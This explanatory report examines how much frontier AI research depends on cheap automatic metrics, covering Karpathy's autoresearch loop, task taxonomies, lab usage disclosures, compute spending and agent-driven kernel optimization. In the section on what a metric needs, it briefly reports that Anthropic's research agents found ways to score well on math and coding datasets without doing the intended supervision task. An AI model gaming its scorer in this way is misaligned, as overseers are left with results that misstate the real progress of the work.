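# How much of frontier AI research is driven by a cheap automatic metric?

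## What does it mean for research to be driven by a cheap automatic metric?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Much of their research consists of changing how a model learns and checking whether the change helped. For some changes, a program can do the checking by running an attempt and computing a number, without human judgment. That number is an automatic metric, or score, and the program is the scorer. The metric is cheap if an attempt takes so little money and time that a researcher can run hundreds.

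A researcher with a cheap automatic metric can hill-climb, which means changing something, measuring the score, keeping the change if the score improves, and repeating. A research task is scored if the researcher can check such a metric while working. Plenty of research is unscored. No program computes whether a question deserves a month of work or what a confusing result means, so researchers rely on their judgment, which many of them call taste.

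The distinction matters more now that AI agents can hill-climb. Agents are AI models that act over many steps with tools, here mostly by writing code and running experiments. If most of the labs' research has a cheap automatic metric, agents may soon do most of that research. That would bring closer recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems improves the next. If little of the research has such a metric, agents' success at hill-climbing is much weaker evidence that these changes are near.

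### The loop in autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later headed AI at Tesla, released *autoresearch*, a small program that shows the loop in nearly pure form (Karpathy, 2026). It leaves an agent to experiment overnight with training a small language model on one graphics processor. The program has three main files. The first holds the data preparation and the scorer, and nobody edits it. The second holds the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it, including the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before a run, such as the learning rate or batch size. The third holds plain-English instructions, which the human edits. These files and the time limit make up the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, compute and limits.

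One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The agent reads the training file and settles on a change, say a higher learning rate or a different layer design.
2. It edits the file.
3. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
4. The scorer computes the validation loss, the model's average prediction error on text held out from training. Lower is better.
5. If the loss fell, the agent keeps the edit. If not, it restores the old file. Then it starts again.

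Karpathy expresses the loss in bits per byte. If the held-out text is $B$ bytes long, and the model gave probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word), the score is $-\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p_i$. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes it possible to compare models with different vocabularies. Giving every run the same five minutes makes other changes comparable too. For example, a bigger model learns more from each step but completes fewer steps, and its score after five minutes shows whether the larger size helped overall. However, results from different machines can't be compared. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night.

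VentureBeat reported that one overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the score by 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. Karpathy then ran an agent for two days on a 12-layer model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, or about one for every 35 experiments.

The loss on a toy model is a proxy, which researchers measure in place of what they care about because it is easier to measure. Karpathy wanted a better time in a speedrun, a public contest to train a model to a fixed mark (usually a validation loss) in the least time or the fewest steps. His project nanochat hosts a speedrun in which entrants must beat GPT-2, a model OpenAI trained in 2019, using one machine with eight H100 chips. The models are compared on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests.

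According to nanochat's *Leaderboard* notes, the agent's changes carried over easily from the 12-layer model to one with 24 layers. This is a small case of transfer across scale, in which an improvement found on a small model still helps a much larger one. Karpathy used the improvement to shorten the training run until the validation loss was only just below that of the previous record. Time to GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, on code he had thought fairly well tuned. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists the speedup among anecdotes about what agents contribute on their own, which seems right because it is one result on one codebase.

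### Is it only hyperparameter tuning?

Karpathy concluded from it, in a passage Kahn quotes, that a swarm of such agents could optimize "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate." If the real metric takes too many resources to evaluate, he said, a more efficient proxy will do, such as training a smaller network. The loop has also worked outside AI research. Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, applied a variant of it to Liquid, the company's twenty-year-old template software. Around 120 automated experiments made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmark, with 974 existing tests to catch any edit that broke something.

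On the podcast No Priors, he called kernels a perfect fit for auto-research. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. A new kernel only has to behave exactly like the old one and run faster. But he also said that "if you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it", and he found the models worse at anything "softer", such as working out what he intended or when to ask him.

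Critics answered that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for good model designs and settings that Google, Microsoft and others had used for years. On Hacker News, one commenter asked how the agent compared with a standard tuning program given the same number of five-minute runs. Karpathy replied that his system was "very far from hyperparameter tuning". He said the agent can rewrite any code, so "the notion of a 'hyperparameter' dissolves". He added that it works in sequence and can find a good value by binary search, while a conventional sweep uses compute to try many values in parallel, and that no human has to alter the code.

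None of that is the measurement the commenter had asked for. In the same reply, Karpathy conceded that many of the agent's changes looked like tuning existing settings, and that the model seemed "unwilling to creatively pursue a research direction". He attributed this half to the model's capability and half to how people were using it. His examples on No Priors fit that concession. The agent had noticed that weight decay (a pull of the model's parameters towards zero) was missing in one part of the network, and that some constants in the optimizer were badly set.

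Karpathy had better evidence later that month. In the discussion below a post by hopechong (2026), *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*, he admitted he had briefly considered the name "autotune", then described a second round in which he had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, an older speedrun project. The agent again did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote new architecture code, some of which helped, and time to GPT-2 fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Another commenter argued that the agent can invent techniques in theory, but that Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past runs to choose the next setting, would have found the vast majority of its actual changes much faster. Both may be right, since the early changes were mostly tuning by Karpathy's own description, and the later ones went further after he had told the agent where to look.

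### The common task method

Researchers used scores to decide which changes to keep long before agents existed. The nanochat project page recommends the same loop to human researchers: editing the code, retraining a 12-layer model for about five minutes, and checking whether the change helped. Machine learning as a whole developed through a slower version of this loop.

*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) gives much of the credit for evaluation-driven research to Charles Wayne, who restarted American funding for speech and language work in the mid-1980s by emphasizing evaluation. The AI boom had collapsed, and according to the survey, no other kind of program could have won funding then. A 2011 talk abstract from AAAS, the American science association, reports that from 1987 on, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organized most of its speech and language research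 around "common task" problems with formal, quantitative evaluation to guard against fraud. According to the abstract, the larger effects were faster communication between researchers and lower barriers for newcomers.

The linguist Mark Liberman did much to spread this account, and the statistician David Donoho adopted it in his essay *50 Years of Data Science*. In his version, a common task has three parts: a public training dataset, a set of competitors, and a referee who scores their entries on test data they never see. Donoho thought this arrangement explained much of machine learning's success.

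Autoresearch replaces the competitors with an agent and shortens a round to five minutes. It also removes a safeguard by giving the agent a score on the held-out text after every run. One user on the project's forum, quoted by VentureBeat, asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The worry is sound in principle, since some of 700 attempts will improve the loss only because they happen to suit that text, and a rule that keeps every improvement will keep those too. In Karpathy's case, the gains held up on a larger model and on a different score, so most of them can't have been such flukes.

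### What a metric needs

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He listed five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the check has little noise, and it ranks solutions by quality. Wei was writing about training AI systems. For steering research, his list reduces to four properties, and a metric that lacks any one of them can fail. The metric has to be automatic, cheap per attempt, precise enough to detect small gains, and close to the real goal.

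The nanochat speedrun is timed, but no automatic test settles whether a change belongs in the code. The maintainer judges that, and may reject a faster recipe if it is convoluted, bloats the code or seems too esoteric.

Cost would have ruled out the speedrun's own metric in 2019, when training GPT-2 took 168 hours and about $43,000. Seven hundred attempts would have cost $30 million and, run one after another, taken more than 13 years. By early March 2026 the same result cost about $48, so 700 attempts would cost about $34,000. A five-minute run on a single chip costs 25 cents at the $3 an hour that nanochat assumes, so 700 of them cost $175. The metric was just as automatic in 2019, but the lower price lets people try many more ideas.

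CORE scores are noisy. Karpathy trained the same recipe seven times and got scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Four of the seven runs beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565. To distinguish two recipes whose true scores differ by 0.001, with the gap at twice its standard error, a researcher would need about 220 runs of each. Validation loss is much smoother, which is why the loop uses it, but it has noise too. A reader of Karpathy's published chart noticed that the last "improvement" the agent kept was a change of random seed from 42 to 137, so the gain was luck. To guard against this, OpenAI requires each new record in a public contest for small models to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of loss), with enough runs to show the improvement at p < 0.01, meaning that luck alone would produce such evidence less than 1% of the time.

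The last property, closeness to the goal, is the hardest to check from inside the loop. Willison describes how Dan Woods had an agent run 90 experiments to make a very large model run fast on a laptop. The agent's version stored most of the model's weights in 2 bits each and produced over 5.5 tokens a second, with no loss of quality on the agent's own limited tests. Woods later found that the 2-bit version could no longer call outside tools properly, so he went back to 4 bits, which slowed the model to 4.36 tokens a second. Anthropic had the same problem in actual research. Its agents were supposed to draw out a strong model's abilities using only a weaker model's supervision, but on the math and coding datasets they found various ways to score well without doing that.

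There are tradeoffs between these properties. Repeating runs makes the metric more precise but costs more money. Moving the test closer to the goal also costs more, because the closest test of a training recipe is a full-size training run. A five-minute run on one chip is cheap, but a commenter below hopechong's post pointed out that a change can speed up the first five minutes and still leave the model stuck at a worse level later.

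### How much, counted how?

The question of how much research is driven by a cheap automatic metric can be read in at least four ways. It can be about the share of researchers' hours that goes into scored tasks, the share of compute that does, or the share of progress that results from them. It can also be about whether unscored work is a bottleneck, so that faster hill-climbing would barely speed up research overall.

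A hypothetical lab shows how much these can differ. Eight people spend nine months assembling a new training dataset, relying mostly on judgment. Tuning can't start until they finish, because the best settings depend on the data. Two people then spend three months supervising agents that tune the training recipe against validation loss. The dataset cuts the cost of training a model of a given quality by a factor of 2, and the tuning cuts it by a further factor of 1.5.

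| | Scored tuning | Unscored dataset work |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | 6 person-months (8%) | 72 person-months (92%) |
| Compute | 80% | 20% |
| Cut in training cost | 1.5 times (37%) | 2 times (63%) |
| Calendar time | 3 months | 9 months |

(The percentages for training cost are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply.) Someone who looked at how the lab uses its chips would conclude that a score drives four fifths of its research, while someone who looked at the payroll would conclude that it drives a thirteenth. If agents became so good that tuning took no time, the project would shrink from twelve months to nine, and the lab would move 1.33 times as fast. Further progress in hill-climbing could not improve on that as long as the dataset took nine months.

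Nanochat's real history is similar. Between late January and mid-March 2026, the time to GPT-2 fell from 3.04 hours to 1.65. On the same logarithmic scale, Karpathy's own early changes account for 16% of the gain, the agent's two rounds for 33%, and a single change of training data for 51%. A contributor named ddudek found that dataset after Karpathy had tried several others without success. The agent could not have found it in the public version of autoresearch, where the data is in the file that nobody edits. Karpathy also could not have used validation loss to judge the change, because changing the data changes the held-out text, so the old and new losses aren't comparable. He had to use the noisier CORE score, which is why he did the seven identical runs.

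Yet the dataset, like the agent's tweaks, was accepted on the basis of a score. Nearly all of nanochat's progress was metric-driven in the sense that a metric determined which changes went in, though agents came up with the changes behind a third of it. People who disagree about the labs are sometimes answering different questions, with one side considering how changes are selected and the other considering who or what proposes them.

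They also disagree in substance. Those who expect metrics to drive most research point out that lab researchers already explore on small models and extrapolate to large ones, so much of this exploration has a score or could have one. Karpathy expects every frontier lab to set swarms of agents tuning small models and to promote the best ideas to larger and larger scales, with humans contributing "on the edges" if they like. He grants that this is far more complex than his few hundred lines of code, but calls the rest "just engineering". On this view, a task often lacks a metric because nobody has built a good proxy yet. Those who doubt it reply that building the proxy is itself the research. Somebody has to decide what is worth measuring, notice when the score no longer tracks the goal, and think of the dataset that the loop had no means of trying, and a faster loop makes none of this easier.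 They add that agents' findings so far lean towards tuning, which programs could partly do before. The hopeful side can answer that the agents' second round already went beyond tuning, and that human researchers also find many of their improvements by trial and error against a score.

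## What does work at a frontier AI lab consist of?

The two sides would probably disagree less if they had a list of what lab researchers do and how much of the work each task makes up. Some descriptions of the job closely resemble Karpathy's loop. *When AI starts writing itself*, a news article in Transformer, calls much of the work painstaking and iterative, and mentions adjusting hyperparameters and running thousands of tests. That description fits part of the work. A fuller list has existed since June 2026, but it is only a first draft, and each task's share of the work is mostly unknown.

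### Epoch AI's task list

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a draft by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It is modelled on O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations down into tasks. Economists use O*NET to estimate which jobs AI will affect, but its tasks are too broad to track AI research. The first task listed for the occupation closest to lab researcher includes developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything a lab does.

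Epoch wanted a more detailed list because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easy to measure, such as compute or the length of the software tasks that agents can finish. These measures can keep rising while agents make no progress on other parts of research. The list would let forecasters check which parts of the job a benchmark covers.

Three Epoch researchers drew up the list from earlier literature and brainstorming. It has over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle from deciding what to work on to reporting the results. Each category is divided into subcategories. "Run", for example, includes monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable. The researchers split a task in two if AI might automate its halves at very different times. They described tasks that need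 taste in more detail, because people disagree about them. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a recipe for post-training, the stage of training after a model has learned to predict text.

Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task:

- **0:** AI adds nothing.
- **1:** AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing, but the work doesn't change.
- **2:** AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a human mostly drives and reviews everything.
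- **3:** AI does large chunks under close direction, and a human makes the calls and stitches the pieces together.
- **4:** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a human supervises and approves.
- **5:** AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective and invites corrections from lab researchers. The ratings also don't show which tasks have a metric. An agent could get a 4 for writing memos even though no program can measure a memo's quality, and a task with a perfect scorer could get a 1 because nobody has given it to an agent yet.

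### Which tasks have a cheap metric?

The verdicts in the table below are this report's interpretation. Epoch did not sort its tasks this way, and someone who works at a lab might reasonably change several of the verdicts. The category descriptions come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use agents.

| Category | What it covers | Is there a cheap automatic metric? |
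|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Missing |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Only a proxy |
| Build | Code and datasets | Exists for much of the code; only a proxy for datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Exists for much of hardware and serving; only a proxy for training runs |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Mostly missing |
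| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Missing |

Speeding up the service that answers users has a real metric. An engineer can make hundreds of changes and, after each one, replay the same requests, measure the delay, and let a program check that the answers haven't got worse. Much of the code under "Build" also has one, since it has to pass tests or run faster. But tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for, and they don't measure whether the next engineer can understand the code.

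Researchers have only a proxy metric for choosing a dataset. They can train small models on several candidate datasets and compare their scores, hoping that the best dataset for a small model also suits a large one. Most research ideas under "Design" also have only a proxy, and an idea has no score at all until somebody builds it. The proxy for a large training run is the loss, which a program can read at every step without extra compute. However, the lab can't restart the run hundreds of times to find out which response to a sudden jump in the loss works best.

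A lab has no cheap metric for deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe. It relies partly on scores from small runs and partly on guesses about whether the gains will last and what else it could do with the chips. If it goes ahead, it sees the result but doesn't learn what the alternative would have produced.

"Analyze" is the hardest category to place, because only some analysis can be checked automatically. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the company's in-house institute, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. The fix could be checked automatically by seeing whether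 the jobs still crashed. There is usually no such check on an explanation of why a finished model does badly on a benchmark, because several explanations may fit the same numbers.

On this reading, the cheap metrics are mostly in the engineering categories, "Build" and "Run". Four of the six categories have no real metric, but their share of the work isn't necessarily two thirds, because the categories differ in size. "Build" could easily take more hours than "Decide" and "Communicate" together.

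### Engineering and ideas in 2024

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs how they worked and what they expected AI to take over. They described a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result. Six emphasized planning and coming up with hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that this was quick compared with the coding and debugging needed to test an idea. Engineering remained a core part of the job even for senior researchers who managed others.

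All eight researchers expected engineering to be the main driver of automation over the next five years, but they disagreed about how fast it would go. Two thought that within five years agents would be writing code and running experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work, judging by how they described their days. Two others expected only modest help from coding assistants, and one of them called a 20–50% gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four were in between. The optimists were right, and the change came before the five years were up. By mid-2026, Anthropic reported that Claude matched or outperformed skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment.

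Owen's sample of eight people is too small to establish how a whole field spends its time, and he did not try to measure hours. The answers also varied widely. He asked what would follow if AI could replace the attention mechanism in an existing model with a sparse version, which relates each word to only some of the others, and then retrain and test the model. One researcher, who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention, said this would automate 60% of their time. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

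Some engineering work also has no obvious automatic check, such as debugging code that throws no error but gives wrong results. Owen's other example was a bug that produced an error on the graphics processor, so anyone could check a fix by rerunning the program. One researcher replied that code that fails without an error is much harder to debug, and that an AI able to do so would be "infinitely more useful".

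The 2024 mix is probably also out of date, because agents are taking over coding and people have more time for deciding and reviewing. The share of human hours spent on scored tasks can therefore fall even while the lab does more scored work than before. Any count that leaves out the agents' hours would make metrics look less important at a time when agents are making the most use of them.

### What the labs have disclosed

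Since then, labs have published figures on their own use of agents. Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This counts lines merged into production, according to a footnote. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Much of the research would be in the experimental code.

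Anthropic also counts the lines of code each engineer merges. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality.

Neither figure measures how much of the work had an automatic score. An agent might time two hundred versions of a kernel and merge forty lines. A tool for browsing experimental results might take four thousand lines, and the only test of its usefulness might be whether colleagues like it. A line count would make the unscored tool look a hundred times bigger than the kernel work.

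Surveys of staff measure something closer to research output. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model. The median respondent estimated that with it they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the testing and safety report published with that model, describes the method. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and points out that METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Even an accurate figure would not show how much of the work relied on an automatic metric, because a fourfold gain could come from agents improving a score or from agents writing code that people then judged by eye.

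The same essay claims that setting direction is a "single-digit fraction" of the work and that Claude can handle the rest, but it gives no measurement to support this. It argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. This is a serious argument for the hopeful side, and it agrees with what Owen's researchers said about how they spent their time. But trial and error doesn't always produce a score, and somebody still has to notice that something has broken.

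Anthropic also reports two bottlenecks. As agents produced more code, human review began to slow the work down, and staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. So work that takes a small fraction of the hours could still limit the overall pace.

OpenAI's report comes closer to a breakdown, because the company sorted its researchers' use of coding agents, measured in tokens, into Epoch's six categories. In January 2026 the main use was code for research and infrastructure. By August use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

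Planning may be a larger part of the lab's work than its share of tokens suggests. OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and what they do in meetings or in their heads uses no tokens. Planning also produces little text. A decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while an agent that watches a training run can fill pages with routine notes. The chart does show that researchers were using agents mainly for the kinds of work in which automatic checks are most common. That could be because the agents are better at such work, or because there is more of it.

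OpenAI's other figures measure volume:

- **Spending:** by mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use, was using over $600 of agent output a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. At the 90th percentile it was over $7,000.
- **Running time:** agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, they had put in less than one.
- **Experiments:** the number per active experimenter in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's compute had also grown a lot.

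"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. An agent's workday isn't equivalent to a person's, because several agents may run at once on attempts that go nowhere. In the total number of experiments, a five-minute run that a program scored counts the same as a run whose results took someone a week to interpret.

Much of this work still seems to depend on people. In the six months before the report, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't say what the interventions were for. Better scorers would remove the need for them if researchers were mostly fixing mistakes that a test could have caught, but would help much less if researchers were mostly explaining what they wanted.

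### Where the compute goes

Spending on chips is easier to trace from outside, and the run that produces a released model is a small part of it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for OpenAI and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share that went to final training runs |
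|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

They estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations each released model needed, the fraction of a chip's top speed the company probably achieved, and the hourly price of chips. The ranges are wide. Most of the uncertainty about MiniMax comes from one family of video models, and without it the company's share drops to about 12%. The shares measure spending. Because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, final runs may account for a larger share of the calculations.

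The share of OpenAI's R&D compute that goes to final training runs may have fallen since 2024. Epoch AI used projections to estimate that the company spent about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, yet the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, which would have left even more for other R&D. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly triple its total for 2025.

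Labs have to split their limited chips between R&D and customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that R&D took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Together with Denain and Wu's figure, the 2024 estimate suggests that roughly two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending that year went to R&D other than final runs. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing to sell shares that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73% for research, model development, internal use and free users.

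This experimental compute covers much more than hill-climbing. It includes generating synthetic training data, basic research and training models that the company never releases. It also includes large rehearsals, or "derisking runs", that prepare for a final run. Epoch AI left these rehearsals out of its estimate for final runs. A rehearsal produces a score, but getting that score is expensive if the run takes weeks on thousands of chips.

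No frontier lab has published the sizes of its runs, but *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) details those for Moshi, a much smaller speech model from the French lab Kyutai. Excluding runs for the underlying language model, 42% of the runs used less than one GPU-day (one chip running for a day), and together these made up a negligible part of the compute. Most of these small runs were for debugging, fine-tuning or training the tokenizer, which cuts the input into pieces. Runs of more than five GPU-years used 43% of the compute for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training.

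Most of a lab's experiments could be small even if a few large ones use most of its compute. Karpathy's autoresearch is on the scale of 700 five-minute runs on one chip, which add up to about two and a half GPU-days. A single run of five GPU-years uses around 750 times as much.

Whether a run is cheap depends on the budget. Most academics could not afford to repeat a $10,000 run hundreds of times. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute outside final runs in 2024 would have paid for 450,000 of them. A frontier lab can therefore hill-climb on much larger models than a hobbyist can, which brings the proxy closer to the real goal. How much of the money it spends this way is not public.

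### What data would give a real share?

Epoch AI suggested that labs classify their internal usage logs by task, separating "writing experiment code" from "deciding what experiment to run next". Anthropic's Clio system already classifies the public's use of Claude in a similar way, without people reading the conversations. OpenAI's chart of tokens, published less than three months after Epoch AI's suggestion, is a first version of such a classification for internal use. To show how much of the work is driven by metrics, the classifier would also need to label whether the agent or the researcher consulted an automatic score during the session, and whether they chose what to keep based on that score.

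Counting decisions would also correct for some tasks being wordier than others. Anthropic has tried this on sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, using a classifier to list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. The data cover users in general, and staff at a frontier lab may delegate more. But a lab could use the same method on its own sessions to record which decisions were based on a score.

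Logs leave out whatever people do away from the agent. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that would cover more of this work, including how researchers divide their time, how productive staff say AI makes them, and how a company distributes its compute. They recommend that companies track these measures, that outside groups build time-tracking software and design surveys, and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. If researchers also noted which tasks had a score, time diaries would supply the hours that Owen's interviews could only suggest.

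To break down its compute, a lab would have to label its jobs by purpose and size. OpenAI can evidently do some of this. After it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments in August 2026, it reported that the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week, and that work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Anthropic seems less able to do this. According to its filing, quoted by Gan, it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan also notes that Anthropic's estimate of safety research's share of research compute (about 6%) relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

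Hours, tokens and chips measure what goes into research. To find the share of progress that metrics drive, a lab could trace each change that went into one released model, recording who or what proposed it, which score or argument got it accepted, and how much it contributed. Measuring the contribution properly would take a lot of compute, because the lab would have to train the model again without the change. It could do that for small models and a few important changes, and would have to estimate the rest.

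## How far does a score settle kernel optimization and hyperparameter tuning?

Speeding up kernels and tuning hyperparameters are probably the closest that lab work comes to pure hill-climbing. In both, a program can score an attempt within minutes, and agents have already improved on code that experts tuned by hand. But a kernel can pass its test and then crash the model that uses it, and a tuning program can only search the settings that someone chose to include.

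### How a program scores a kernel

The scorer checks that a new kernel computes the same thing as the code it replaces by running both on the same test inputs and comparing the outputs. The outputs rarely match to the last digit, because adding numbers in a different order changes how the results are rounded, so the scorer allows small differences. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance at 0.001 for KernelBench, a public benchmark of 250 kernel-writing problems.

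If the outputs disagree, the new kernel gets no credit. If they agree, the scorer times both versions. It usually does this for several input shapes (array dimensions) and takes the geometric mean of the speedups, $\left(\prod_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{\text{old}}/t_j^{\text{new}}\right)^{1/n}$. A kernel that is twice as fast on one shape and half as fast on another therefore scores 1, which is no gain.

Many speedups come from fusing two operations into one kernel. Suppose a model adds a constant to each of a billion numbers and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At 2 bytes per number, the array takes up 2 GB. Two separate kernels would each read 2 GB from memory and write 2 GB back, moving 8 GB in total. On a chip that moves 4,000 GB a second, this takes 2 milliseconds, and the arithmetic adds almost no time. A fused kernel applies ReLU while each number is still on the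 processor, so it moves only 4 GB and takes 1 millisecond. The scorer can confirm that the output is the same and that the fused kernel is faster.

FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels, uses a more elaborate version of this idea. Attention scores every token against every other, so an input of 32,768 tokens needs a table of over a billion scores. FlashAttention works through the table in tiles and keeps running totals, so it never has to store the whole table.

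### What agents have found

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) was an early agent used for this work. Gemini models write programs, a scorer evaluates them, and the better ones go into the prompts for later rounds. It found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into blocks, which made an important kernel for training Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

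AlphaEvolve also wrote a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Engineers scored candidate rules on a simulator fed with past workloads. The winning rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the company now regularly uses the agent to design its next AI chips. The agent also found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, a job that had previously taken people months.

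AlphaEvolve's underlying models stay fixed while it searches. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which keeps training the model on the one problem it is trying to solve. The reward is higher for a shorter runtime, and zero for a kernel that fails its tests. A run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500. The team tried it on TriMul, an operation in the protein-structure program AlphaFold. GPU MODE, a programmers' community, had held a contest for TriMul kernels.

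| Chip | Best human kernel (microseconds) | TTT-Discover (microseconds) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,532 | 2,198 | 51% |
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,371 | 1,161 | 15% |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,039 | 914 | 12% |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 1,556 | 38% |

The team claims an improvement of more than 15% on every chip, but its B200 figures fall slightly short of that. The results on chips other than the H100 are more impressive than they look, because the reward counted only the time on the H100. A large budget and a good scorer would not have been enough by themselves. When the same model made 25,600 attempts without learning from them, its best kernel took almost four times as long on the H100 as the best human-written kernel.

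The contest's organizers reviewed the winning kernel and found that it used much the same strategy as the best human entries but carried it out better, mainly by fusing complicated operations that most people had left separate. They also warned that its use of 16-bit numbers for intermediate results, which the contest's tolerance allowed, could make the calculation unstable in a full workload. In another GPU MODE contest, for an attention kernel used by DeepSeek's models, TTT-Discover did not beat the top human entry by a statistically significant margin.

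TTT-Discover's TriMul record did not last. *EurekAgent* (2026) regraded the leading kernels on one A100 in June, and TTT-Discover's kernel came sixth, while one from a newer agent was about 10.8% better.

Attention is a harder target because experts have already spent months optimizing the kernels for each new generation of chips. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an agent work on an attention kernel for NVIDIA's B200 chip for seven days without human help. The agent explored over 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. The last version was up to 3.5% faster than the kernel in NVIDIA's cuDNN library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, though on some of the shorter inputs the differences were within measurement noise.

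### Does the agent need more than a score?

An experiment from November 2026 suggests that it can. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents the same task, writing an attention kernel for NVIDIA's H200, with the same scorer in the same week. One agent worked alone. Its harness supplied documentation, lessons from earlier attempts and summaries of where the kernel was losing time, and picked which of sixteen listed techniques to try next. After 133 steps and about $660 of model use, its kernel had stalled at half the speed of FlashAttention-3.

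The other agent had ordinary developer tools and a person who occasionally asked it a short question, such as whether the rival kernel was faster on the chip or only in total elapsed time. It reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3. In longer campaigns, the team's method produced kernels averaging 1.16 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 and 1.46 times the speed of FlashAttention-4. People sent 162 messages while the agents made about 11,500 tool calls. According to the team, every large gain followed a question that moved the agent to a different part of the system or rejected a limit it had claimed, and none followed a message that supplied information.

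If that is right, the first agent could tell from the score that its kernel was slow, but not where to look for improvements. But the same team built both agents and compared them on a single task, so the poor result may be due as much to the harness as to the lack of a person. Chen and colleagues' agent managed without a person, though it had a supervising program that reviewed its progress and suggested new directions when it got stuck.

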